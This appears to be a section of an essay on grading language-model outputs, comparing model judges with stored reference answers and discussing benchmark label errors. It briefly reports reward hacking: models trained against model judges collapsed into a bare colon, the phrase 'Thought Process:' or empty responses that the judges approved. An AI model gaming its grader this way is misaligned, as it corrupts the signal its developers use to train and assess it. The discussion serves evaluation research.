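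Leaving the decision to another model works best when that model is at least as capable as the one it judges. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 graded translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that compiled, but a review found a real translation error in only 4 of them. For most of the weaker systems, at least 78% of the rejections were justified. The reviewers were also models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, had written some of the translations under review, so its verdicts deserve some caution. However, Lean proofs showed that nine pairs of differently graded translations were equivalent.

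Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading models, used as judges, provide about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. They also describe a model judge that worked without a reference answer. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model it judged grew stronger.

Labels from a model carry its conventions as well as its knowledge. The copy of Qwen3-8B trained on Gemini's labels was learning to agree with Gemini, which helped because Gemini agreed with the physicians more often than the old labels did. A developer that labels data with its strongest model and then trains that model on the labels has no such outside source of improvement.

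### Judging once or judging every response

A person or a model can rate each response instead of checking it against a stored answer. One argument for deciding the correct answer in advance is that the response cannot influence the decision. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language models acting as judges approved a response that consisted only of a colon. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A program that compares an answer with a stored answer such as 1/3 does not have this weakness.

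Stored answers also take much less work to check than individual responses. A run as long as those of Shao and colleagues produces 307,200 responses but uses at most 19,200 references. Anyone can check the references before training, and correcting one fixes the reward for every later response to that problem. If people rate each response instead, they can disagree about every one. In *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations they had both graded.

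The opposing view is that a stored answer preserves its author's mistakes. A human rater who misreads one response may read the next one properly, but a wrong reference answer is wrong every time it is used. Errors are also more common on hard problems. Tests that reject valid fixes were far more common among the SWE-Gym tasks that the model never solved, and a strong model has most to learn from the problems that nobody can label confidently. Perhaps most important, the grading program does not check the argument. GPT-6 Astra's answers led physicists to their own mistakes because people went back and checked. In an ordinary training run, the same answers would have earned 0 and nobody would have noticed the mistakes.

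This second view is right about hard problems, and model judges don't solve the difficulty. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without a reference rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Replacing the answer key with such a judge would leave errors concentrated on hard problems and add the risk that a response could persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. The first view is stronger for school mathematics and other problems that many people can check.

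A correction to a benchmark reaches only the developers who download it. The makers of MedCalc-Bench released several revised versions starting in November 2025, with only brief notes on what had changed. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce scores that Anthropic published on the benchmark in January 2026, and concluded that the scores were probably computed with the original labels. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list at least five versions in use of miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, and researchers often don't report which one they used.

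Repairing reference answers after models have responded also gives up some of the protection of deciding early, because the models' outputs can sway the people making the repairs. Ansari and colleagues' physicists worked out missing references themselves but also reviewed the models' responses. Chandra and colleagues widened their answer key after seeing which conventions the models had chosen. That was fair in their case but would be a bad general practice. Ye and colleagues avoided most of the problem by hiding both labels from the physician.

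Even their procedure sent physicians only the cases where the model's label differed from the old one. It did not send them the 601 labels that the model confirmed, or the 160 cases on which its five copies did not agree, which Ye and colleagues think are among the hardest in the set.
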